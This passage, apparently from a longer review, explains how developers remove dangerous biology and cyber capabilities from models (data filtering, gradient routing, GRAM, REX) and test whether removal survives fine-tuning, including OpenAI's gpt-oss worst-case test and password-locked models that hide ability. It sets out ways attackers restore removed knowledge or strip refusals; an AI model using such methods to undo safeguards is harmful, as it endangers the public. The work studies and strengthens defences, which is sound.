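| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, recovery took just over 20 times as many tokens with DETER as with document filtering alone. This advantage grew with each increase in model size, starting at threefold for the smallest model. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the largest model's pretraining data, and the multiple is large partly because recovery took so few tokens with filtering alone.

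The result also depends on the measure. On questions about medicine, DETER no longer outperformed token filtering by the end of a longer round of fine-tuning, though it still outperformed document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi have not tested the method on a hazardous subject or on a model with more than about a billion parameters.

DETER did some harm to other abilities. In the largest model, it lowered performance on biology questions more than document filtering did, but less than token filtering or RMU did. Starting the suppression later in pretraining made recovery even harder, but in larger models it did more damage to the abilities the researchers wanted to keep.

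### Viruses in protein and genome models

Developers of biological models already filter their training data. These models learn from protein or DNA sequences much as language models learn from text, and researchers use them to predict the effect of a mutation or to design new molecules. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* reports that the company removed viral data from the training set of ESM3-open, its downloadable protein model. The company also removed some proteins that come from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, and filtered potentially harmful keywords out of the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

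The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that the model predicted the sequences of these viruses poorly, and that its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the measured effects. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* says the researchers "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about the excluded pathogens. These results support that claim for the released model, but the tests did not cover fine-tuned versions.

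Later researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded viral genomes, which improved some of its dual-use abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability the fine-tuning restored. They avoided this problem by training both filtered and unfiltered protein models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

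The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8 percent of the data, while the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11 percent. In models with 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but damaged performance on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. Neither filter noticeably affected the models' ability to predict the sequences of other proteins. A developer could therefore use a broad filter, but a narrow one would provide much of the benefit.

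The damage grew with model size but was uneven across virus families. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for more than three quarters of the lost ability to predict viral sequences, probably in part because the unfiltered models were best at that family. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions of mutation effects had worsened. A filter can therefore lower average performance across all viruses while having little effect on performance for the ones that matter most.

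Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, in the 3-billion-parameter model, cost between $47 and $79 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding the data because most of it is public. Recovery cost more in larger models, and the cost might become a serious obstacle to recovery in much larger ones. Even so, they conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and recommend also controlling access to the models or the data.

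### What filtering cannot keep out

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use information missing from their training data when the prompt supplies it. They wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and asked them with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, the filtered models did well. The researchers note that someone who can find such passages with a search tool needs the model less. Circuit breaking prevented the models from using the passage, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both supplied the passage and fine-tuned the model.

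Some of an unwanted ability may also come from harmless data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. Its predictions for viral proteins improved, closing 63 percent of the gap between it and the unfiltered model, which had not been fine-tuned. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so the filter had still removed some of the ability. But the filtered model had learned general principles about proteins that also apply to viruses, and no filter aimed at viruses could have removed them.

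Filtering seems to work better for removing factual knowledge than general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues found that models another group had trained without toxic text didn't consistently resist hostile fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a filter can find, while being rude or going along with a harmful request takes no special knowledge. This explanation fits the results so far, but they did not run an experiment that isolates the cause.

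Stability AI could loosen its filter by training its existing model further, but a developer that finds its filter too loose has to pretrain a new model or fall back on unlearning. Testing several filter thresholds on small models first, as Rathi and Radford did, reduces the risk of choosing one that is too loose. Small models may understate the filter's effect, however, because filtering weakened the unwanted capability more in larger models.

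### Restoring what the model never learned

A developer can restore the capability by training the filtered model on the withheld data. If the developer kept that data, it has an advantage over outsiders because the filter has already sorted it. The experiments on recovery suggest that the extra training is small compared with pretraining. The restored model may differ slightly from one trained on all the data from the start. After Maiwald and colleagues restored viral knowledge to their 650-million-parameter models, the models became slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins.

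The alternative is to train a second model on unfiltered data alongside the public one, as O'Brien and colleagues did for research. The developer can then restore the capability by loading the unfiltered model, and can measure what the filter removed by comparing the two. But the developer has to keep the unfiltered model secure for as long as the capability is dangerous, and for a large model, a second pretraining run would usually cost far more than fine-tuning on the withheld data.

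The developer of a hosted model may not need to change its weights to give trusted users knowledge that was filtered out of training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting the filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. This relies on the model's ability to use information it is given, which is a weakness in an open-weight release. It would work best for looking up facts. A task that requires deep familiarity with a subject would probably still need a model trained on it. Removable modules are an attempt to get both that model and the filtered one from a single training run.

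## Training a model with parts that can be taken out

*Removable modules* are meant to let a developer restore a withheld capability without further training or a second model. The developer trains the model once, on all the data, using a method that puts most of what it learns about each sensitive subject into a separate small group of weights. The developer publishes the model without that group, keeps the group in a separate file, and puts it back to restore the capability. Outsiders have only the published part, and in small-scale tests, recovering the subject from that part was almost as hard as recovering it from a model never trained on the subject.

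### Choosing where a model learns

Ordinary training spreads knowledge through the whole network. For each batch of text, the training program calculates a *gradient* for every weight, which indicates how to change that weight to predict the text better, and then adjusts all the weights at once. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, made the adjustment depend on what the text is about. In its simplest form, the rule is

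$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, m_w(x) \, g_w(x)$$

Here $w$ is a weight, $g_w(x)$ is its gradient on the text $x$, $\eta$ is a small step size, and $m_w(x)$ is a mask that the developer sets. In ordinary training the mask is always 1. If the developer sets it to 0 on virology text for every weight outside a chosen region, only that region learns from the text, though the whole network still helps predict it.

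One of the researchers explained the reasoning in a talk, also called *Gradient Routing*. Penalising a model for a capability can teach it not to show the capability without removing it. Gradient routing lets the model learn the capability but controls which part of the model learns it.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single number in its internal state. Afterwards "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also closely tied to that number, although the researchers had not routed those words. They call this *absorption*. Once a region specialises in a subject, the model tends to use it for related text too, so it is less likely to learn the same things elsewhere. This could make missed documents less of a problem for routing than for filtering. When a filter misses a document, the model learns from it as usual,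 but in a routed model much of that learning may go into the part the developer will delete.

In a crude first test on a dangerous subject, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "influenza", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a 700-million-parameter model. Deleting those neurons hurt the model's performance on ordinary text about as much as on virology text, so the researchers had to repair it with a little more general training. They then trained it on two virology documents to see whether the knowledge came back. Its loss on virology text remained 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text.

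### Selective gradient masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, improved on this with *selective gradient masking* (SGTM). The original method blocks gradients as they pass back through the network, which also disturbs the training of other weights. SGTM calculates every gradient normally and sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the update. It also switches off the reserved weights while the model trains on some of the harmless text, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.

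The researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. After deleting those heads and neurons, they had to fine-tune the model on 92 million tokens of biology before it predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model did. A model whose training data excluded all articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment also needed 92 million tokens, and one whose data excluded only the biology articles needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU needed 13 million. The method reduced general knowledge by about as much as a 5 percent cut in training compute would.

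SGTM also worked well when some labels were missing. In a smaller bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model whose training data included about one million tokens of Spanish.

But SGTM was poor at restoration. With its biology weights still in place, the Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15 percent of the compute. A developer would have had a well-protected public version but a restored version of little use. Looser masks and more reserved neurons raised the figure to 70 percent, but they also raised it from about 1 percent to 12 percent for the model with those neurons deleted.

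### How GRAM works

*Gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM), published in 2026 by AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, aims to make both versions good. Before training, the developer adds extra neurons to every layer, in one group per category. All the groups for one category make up its module. In the main experiment of Roland and colleagues, each group was a tenth as wide as the layer's ordinary block of neurons, and each module had 49 million weights in a model of about 800 million. With four categories, the output of a block is

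$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=1}^{4} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the activations entering the block, $E_{\text{core}}$ is the general neurons, and $E_i$ is the group for category $i$. The switch $m_i$ is 1 if that group is on and 0 if it is off.

When the model trains on virology text, it makes predictions with the general neurons and the virology group, and the other groups are off. The virology group always learns from the text, but in the main experiment Roland and colleagues froze the general weights on only about half of these batches, although Anthropic writes in its summary that they are frozen whenever the model encounters such text. Freezing them every time isolates the subject better but makes the model worse overall, even at that subject.

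The program always updates the general weights on general text. In a fifth of the general-text batches, it also switches on one randomly chosen module. Without this step, general performance is worse when a module is present. If the program switches on a module in every batch, the model comes to depend on the modules and gets worse when they are removed.

After training, the developer can keep or delete each module. If it hosts the model, it can turn modules on or off for different customers. For an open-weight release, it has to delete the unwanted module's weights from the file, because anyone could turn a switched-off module back on by editing the software, as with the mask on Chameleon's image output.

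Each of the four modules can be turned on or off independently, which gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, ranging from one with no modules to one with all four. Producing the same 16 versions by filtering would take 16 training runs.

### Children's stories

Roland and colleagues express their results as a *compute ratio*, which compares each version with an ordinary model trained on all the data:

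$$\text{CR} = \frac{s(\ell_{\text{version}})}{s(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

Here $\ell$ is the final loss on a subject, and $s(\ell)$ is the number of training steps the ordinary model needs to reach that loss. A ratio of 0.5 means the version predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training.

The first experiment used a model with 26 million parameters and two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics had modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it kept and 0.77 on those it removed, almost the same as separately filtered models (0.96 and 0.78). One test story began with a boy waking to a strange whirring outside his home. The model continued with a small, glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when the module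 was deleted.

Some topics were much easier to remove than others. Roland and colleagues measured 0.61 for deadlines but 0.90 for bygone eras after deleting every module. A model trained without any stories labelled "bygone eras" also scored 0.90, so it must have learned most of what it needed from the other stories.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For the second experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. They compared GRAM with three alternatives. The first was filtering, with a separate model for each version. The second was *LoRA*, which here meant training a small add-on for each subject on top of a frozen, filtered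 model. The third was MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about forbidden text. The table gives average compute ratios. The researchers measured those in the last column after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of each removed subject.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
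| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtering plus LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt removed the most capability at first, but fine-tuning restored nearly all of it. GRAM resisted fine-tuning almost as well as filtering did and performed better on the subjects it kept. However, its training sampled the specialised texts three or four times as often as their share of the data would imply, which probably helped.

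The ratio varies widely between the subjects behind these averages. In the GRAM version that kept only virology, it was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Without its cybersecurity module, this version therefore predicted cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model about three quarters of the way through training. The published averages imply a ratio of about 0.7 for virology when that module is deleted. GRAM did not cause these high ratios, since the filtered model with only its virology LoRA add-on scored 0.72 on cybersecurity, although it had not trained on the cybersecurity papers. Much of what helps a model predict these papers is also in ordinary code and science.

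LoRA add-ons are also removable modules, and in this experiment they did as well as GRAM. The argument for GRAM's more complicated training depends on two further tests. When the researchers switched on all four modules at once, GRAM scored 0.95 on virology and 0.90 on general text, while LoRA fell to 0.78 and 0.76. GRAM scored 0.96 on general text with only the virology module on, so adding the other modules lowered its score. The published results cover six of the 16 possible versions: no modules, each module alone, and all four together.

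The other test removed the labels from half of the training data. GRAM's ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, while filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as harmless, both scored 0.85. After fine-tuning, GRAM still led filtering, but by less (0.76 against 0.85). GRAM's advantage when labels are missing is the strongest argument for it, because real labels are never complete. But the researchers removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss borderline documents. They have not yet tested that kind of error.

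### Seven sizes

The third experiment repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, GRAM's ratio on removed subjects fell from 0.70 to 0.42, and filtering's from 0.67 to 0.42. After fine-tuning, GRAM's ratio was 1.09 in the smallest model, a complete recovery, but only 0.45 in the largest.

Some of this improvement comes from the test's design. The attacker always had half a million tokens per subject, which is about a fifth of the smallest model's training data on each subject but only 0.2 percent of the largest model's. A real attacker would probably use more data against a bigger model. The ratios are also relative to ordinary models, which improve with size. Absolute performance matters more for judging the risk of misuse, and Roland and colleagues note that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute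 terms.

In their posts, the researchers describe the gap as widening on virology, but the figures come from versions that kept virology and lost the other three subjects. The scaling results therefore don't show how well GRAM removes virology from larger models.

### Prediction is not use

AE Studio has made much broader claims for GRAM. According to its newsletter, one of the researchers, Judd Rosenblatt, argued in The Wall Street Journal that the United States should build the world's most capable open-weight model, with the dangerous capabilities removed before release. He wrote that a GRAM-trained model behaved as if it had never learned the dangerous information, even after attackers tried to retrain it on that information. The experiments support this only for models of up to 5 billion parameters and for an attacker with half a million tokens.

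They also measured only how well the GRAM models predict text, not whether they can answer questions about viruses or find software vulnerabilities. Loss usually tracks such abilities, but a ratio of 0.7 could mean that a model knows most of virology or that it has mainly learned how scientists write. The models also had not gone through the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether that would strengthen the separation or weaken it. Anthropic has not used GRAM in a production model and is unsure whether it ever will.

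A reader of the discussion forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. A reply under the post by Roland and colleagues argued that GRAM would still help if a model got the knowledge from its prompt, because the developer could monitor what users paste in and because supplying millions of tokens of virology in a prompt takes extra computing. Monitoring prompts is possible only for hosted models.

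### Moving knowledge in a finished model

Developers have to choose GRAM's categories before pretraining, so if an evaluation of the finished model reveals an unexpected danger, there is no module to delete. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to solve this with REX, which moves knowledge into removable parts after pretraining.

REX works on *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Jin and colleagues found the experts used more for text on the dangerous subject than for general text. They copied eight per layer as new, removable experts and weakened the originals. They then trained the model further, using dangerous text to update only the new experts and general text to update only the old ones, while the router learned to send each kind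 of text to the matching experts. Finally, they deleted the new experts and used RMU to suppress any dangerous knowledge that remained.

Unlike Roland and colleagues, they tested the result with questions. On WMDP's biology questions, where guessing scores 25 percent, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score fell from 83.2 to 32.4 percent. Its score on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 82.4 to 77.2 percent. Across the three models they tested, biology and health subjects made up 15 percent of the MMLU questions but accounted for more than half of the drop in score, so students and doctors would notice the removal most.

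Deleting the experts caused only part of the drop. In another model, Intern-S2, it lowered the biology score from 79.4 to 64.3 percent, and the RMU step lowered it further, to 29.6 percent. Outsiders can often reverse RMU with little further training of the model.

The paper's main claim is that the removal survives fine-tuning. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the REX version of Qwen scored 42.8 percent on the biology questions, while a version treated only with RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent. But Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the REX model with its removable experts attached, so that the experts could absorb whatever the model relearned, and then took them out. Only the developer can do this, so the result doesn't measure what an outsider could recover from the published file. It is encouraging for a developer that wants to turn a modular model into a chatbot, a step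 GRAM's researchers have not tested.

### If a module leaks

A module is most dangerous when the rest of the model is already public. Someone who obtains it can add it to the published weights and gain the capability immediately, without training data or any knowledge of the subject. None of these studies simulated a leak, but Jin and colleagues came close when they put the deleted experts back into the cleaned Qwen model. Its biology score rose from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, nearly the original level. In GRAM, switching the virology module back on brought the compute ratio back to about 0.98.

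Modules are also small enough to copy easily. At 16 bits per weight, one for GRAM's 800-million-parameter model takes up about 100 megabytes, and one for the 5-billion-parameter model about 700. The developer has to guard each module as carefully as the complete model, for as long as people use the public version. If a module leaks, the developer can't recall it or change the published weights on other people's computers so that the module no longer works with them.

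A leak would still do less damage than the theft of a complete, unfiltered model. If the developer stores the modules separately, someone who steals one gets one subject rather than all four. If the general weights have never been public, the stolen module is of little use without them. It would probably not work with a later model trained from scratch either, because its neurons were trained to process the activations of one particular network.

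## Testing whether the capability is gone

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer that has removed a capability needs evidence that the removal worked. A few direct questions aren't enough, because a model can fail them and still have the knowledge. The developer also has to question the model in other ways, try to restore the capability, and check what else the model has lost.

### The pass criterion

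A removal passes if the exact file to be released meets two conditions. The loss of retained abilities must stay below one limit. The best score that testers can get on the removed capability must stay below another, whichever question format they use and whatever they do to the weights within a stated recovery budget. In symbols, adapted from Proud and Fram, the two conditions are

$$U(w_0) - U(w) \le \epsilon$$

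$$\max_{r,\, f} \; S_f\big(\text{convert}(r(w))\big) \le \tau$$

Here $w_0$ is the original weights, $w$ is the weights after the removal, $U$ is the score on retained abilities and $\epsilon$ is the largest acceptable loss. In the second condition, $r$ is any recovery attempt possible within the budget (including leaving the weights alone), $f$ is a question format, and $S_f$ is the score in that format. "Convert" puts the weights into the number format in which people will run the model, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable score.

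The maximum makes the second condition demanding. If 19 attempts at recovery fail and the twentieth works, the removal has failed.

Passing a test shows only that the removal held up against the formats and the budget that the testers tried. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) compare safeguard tests to burglary ratings for safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't show whether it could withstand a longer attack. Likewise, a developer can report that a removal withstood 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, but not that the capability is gone for good.

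### The procedure

1. Measure the original model on the capability and on everything it should keep. Stop it from refusing first, or a low score may only reflect its unwillingness to answer.
2. Write down the limits, the question formats and the recovery budget before seeing any results. For the Perl removals, Proud and Fram allowed a drop of less than 10 percentage points in Python and in Bash. They also allowed the loss on general text to rise by less than 0.05, which means the model gives each correct token about 5 percent less probability on average.
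3. After the removal, ask for the same facts in several ways, such as direct questions, unfinished sentences, multiple choice and yes-or-no questions.
4. Test related abilities, starting with the closest. For virology these would be general microbiology and medicine, followed by unrelated skills such as arithmetic, and by the model's refusals on other subjects.
5. Run a bounded fine-tuning test. Testers retrain copies of the release file within the budget, some on the removed subject and some on harmless text, and repeat each run several times. The testing framework *TamperTest* measures the model throughout the run, which catches a peak that a single reading at the end would miss.
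6. Give the same training to a model that never learned the material. If the edited model relearns much faster, the knowledge was still in its weights.
7. Repeat the tests on converted and compressed copies, since rounding the weights can undo a removal.

The comparison in step 6 also shows how much of an apparent recovery comes from the test itself. In Proud and Fram's experiment with copied name entries, recall rose from 6 percent to as much as 82 percent. But the same kind of transplant raised recall from 3 to 60 percent in a model that had never seen those names, so most of the recovered knowledge could have come from the copied entries. Training a large reference model from scratch would cost far too much, so developers may have to use a smaller pair of models.

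Some developers test only with prompts. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues point out that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, because an untried prompt might draw out something worse. They also found that the success of some attacks on a model's weights or activations correlated with the success of held-out prompts, so tampering tests are useful for hosted models too. Testing only with fine-tuning is also inadequate. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or activations with far fewer resources, without changing the weights.

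### An invented score sheet

Suppose a developer has tried to remove a model's knowledge of lock-picking. The developer asks the model about the same 200 facts in three formats and tests three abilities it should have kept. The developer has decided in advance that the model may know at most 10 percent of the answers and may lose at most 5 percentage points on any of those abilities. The scores are invented and show the percentage of correct answers.

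| Test | Before | After | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 78 | 3 | at most 10 | Pass |
| Unfinished sentences | 74 | 8 | at most 10 | Pass |
| Multiple choice, four options | 84 | 61 | at most 32.5 | Fail |
| Installing and repairing locks | 81 | 78 | at least 76 | Pass |
| General knowledge | 70 | 69 | at least 65 | Pass |
| Arithmetic | 75 | 74 | at least 70 | Pass |

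The limit for multiple choice is higher because a model can guess. If $s$ is the score and $g$ is what guessing alone would earn, the share of answers the model knows is roughly

$$k = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

With four options, $g$ is 0.25, so a model that knows 10 percent of the answers scores 32.5 percent. A score of 61 percent means the model knows about 48 percent of the answers, compared with 79 percent before the removal. It still recognises nearly half of the answers, although it can now state hardly any of them.

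A developer that tested only direct questions would have released this model. A developer that averaged the three formats might have released it too, since the average fell from 79 to 24 percent. The multiple-choice result is enough to fail the model without a fine-tuning test, because the criterion depends on the highest score.

The value of $g$ needs to be chosen carefully, because a model can sometimes score well without knowing the answers. Always choosing the longest answer, for instance, earned 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions. If the lock-picking questions had the same flaw, a score of 61 percent would mean the model knew only 28 percent of the answers. The removal would still fail the test, but a model that had scored 45 percent would have failed wrongly, since it could have earned that score by choosing the longest answers.

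### How durability tests went wrong

Qi and colleagues reran the published tests of two defences meant to survive fine-tuning, RepNoise and Tamper Attack Resistance (TAR). TAR first scrambles a model's activations on forbidden text, much as RMU does, and then trains the model so that the scrambling survives simulated attacks. The TAR researchers had reported resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues mostly used attacks that the original researchers had claimed their defences could withstand, and both defences failed.

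Much of the difference was due to chance. The RepNoise researchers' software always presented the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the training speeds, the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as one with no defence. They also repeated three hazardous-biology attacks on TAR. The original paper had reported that two of them failed completely and the third reached about 45 percent on WMDP. With five runs each, the best result for every attack was over 60 percent, close to the score before the removal. The original figures were within the range of the new runs, so they were accurate but unrepresentative. Switching to a widely used training program made the attacks even more reliable.

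The TAR paper also averaged its results over 28 attacks. Most of these were variations on a single method, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the defence. An average can hide a failure like this. If 26 attacks left a model at 25 percent accuracy and two raised it to 60, the average would be 27.5 percent, close to what guessing would score, but an outsider would use one of the two attacks that worked.

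Even without fine-tuning, an early version of the TAR model had more biology knowledge than its score suggested. It scored about 25 percent on WMDP's biology questions when testers counted whichever of the four letters the model rated most likely as its answer. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual conversation format and had GPT-4o or a person read the full reply, the score rose above 45 percent. The TAR researchers had meanwhile found that their retain set accidentally included biology texts, and a corrected version no longer had this weakness.

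The corrected version had other problems. It often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Its score on MMLU fell from 65.7 to 55.0 percent, which a developer might accept, but its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 74.4 to 4.8 percent. In one test, it also complied with 32 percent of harmful requests on other subjects, up from 22 percent. A developer that measured retained abilities with MMLU alone would have missed both the loss in mathematics and the increased compliance with harmful requests.

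Qi and colleagues propose testing whether a model's knowledge of a subject is gone by training it on data that contains nothing about that subject, which should not bring the knowledge back. In a model defended with RepNoise, training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the willingness and ability to answer harmful questions. In a model defended with TAR, training on the retain set, which is text the model was supposed to keep, recovered most of the hazardous biology. Both results suggest that the knowledge had stayed in the weights. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, and ask researchers to state exactly which attacks a defence has withstood.

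### Models with a known hidden capability

When a fine-tuning test recovers nothing, either the capability is gone or the test was too weak to find it. Trying the test first on a model with a known hidden ability helps testers tell which. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues built such models for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to get the good answers without the password, and compared the results with the model's score when given the password to measure how much their methods missed.

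For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the model learns less from a single letter and can memorise it more easily. A recovery test with ten multiple-choice examples could therefore miss a capability that was fully intact. On another task, explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference answers never raised the model's score to the level it reached with the password. Without that level for comparison, testers would have mistaken the lower score for the model's full ability.

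The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on answers from a weaker model, it did not fully recover the capability, however many they added. Without good examples, they could often recover the capability by rewarding correct answers, but only if the locked model already got some right. Training on problems from one field also usually restored performance in the others, even when each field had its own password.

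Password-locked models are probably easy to unlock. In an experiment with very small models, those trained from the start to hide the ability needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Greenblatt and colleagues also did not try to make their models resist attack, and a capability may be hidden in more complicated ways than by one password. A test that unlocks a password-locked model may therefore still miss a better-hidden capability, though a test that fails to unlock one is certainly too weak. For a similar reason, Proud and Fram did not attack models edited by one of their localisation methods. Their attacks had restored less than half of what ordinary RMU had removed, so another failure would have been uninformative.

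### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best-documented recovery test by a large developer was done on gpt-oss, the two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how they tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could before its release. They wanted to know the most an attacker could get out of the weights, which is what the second half of the pass criterion limits.

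They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its other abilities. They then trained separate versions for biology, with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. That budget is far larger than researchers usually test. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the longest fine-tuning run in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, and $1 million is 5,000 times as much.

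Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), OpenAI's hosted model o3 and, where scores were available, human experts. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what a skilled attacker could extract from the hosted model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat.

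On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open-weight model, though on most tests another open-weight model came close to the version OpenAI planned to release. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The release version scored zero on long questions about biological threats because it refused them, while the retrained version beat the expert score, so testers have to remove refusals before measuring capability. The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original model had not refused those tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor use of time and tools.

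The study also suggests that partial removal may have little effect. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from gpt-oss's pretraining data and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well on biology. The models differed in other ways too, so this is only a rough check.

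OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that their results were one factor in the decision to release the weights.

The study fell short of the pass criterion in a few ways. It used a near-final version of the model, not the release file. The training data was fairly small, and Wallace and colleagues did not add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, which they say might have raised the scores further. They also did not retrain the competing open-weight models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available.

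METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI says it adopted nine. One recommendation was to report how many failures came from refusal and how many from lack of ability, and OpenAI added results for a version trained only to stop refusing. METR also asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share them, so outsiders can check the scores but not how they compare with the thresholds. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but METR says its conclusions did not change.

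The AI company Thinking Machines later ran a narrower test before releasing its Inkling models. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests and found them comparable to existing open-weight models on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. The paper doesn't mention any further training on those subjects, so the test measured capabilities that the models' refusals had hidden, but not how much further training on good data could add for an attacker.

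### How much testing a model needs

A small model with an obscure skill removed doesn't need an expensive test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends starting with cheap tests, such as simple multiple-choice questions. If a model clearly fails those, it is unlikely to succeed at harder tasks, and evaluators may be able to rule out elevated risk without further testing.

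That reasoning works for an unedited model. After a removal, failure on a simple test is much weaker evidence that the capability is gone, because the developer has trained the model to fail and the knowledge may still be there. If the edited model still does well on multiple choice, the removal has failed and the developer can skip the fine-tuning test. If it does badly, the developer has to go on to the more expensive steps, with a budget based on how much harm the capability could do and who is likely to want it.

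Few developers test that thoroughly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, a 2025 paper that introduced tools for testing models with and without their safeguards, found no public evidence that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models after removing those safeguards. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices for evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Developers followed all four practices for only one family, and for most families they followed none.

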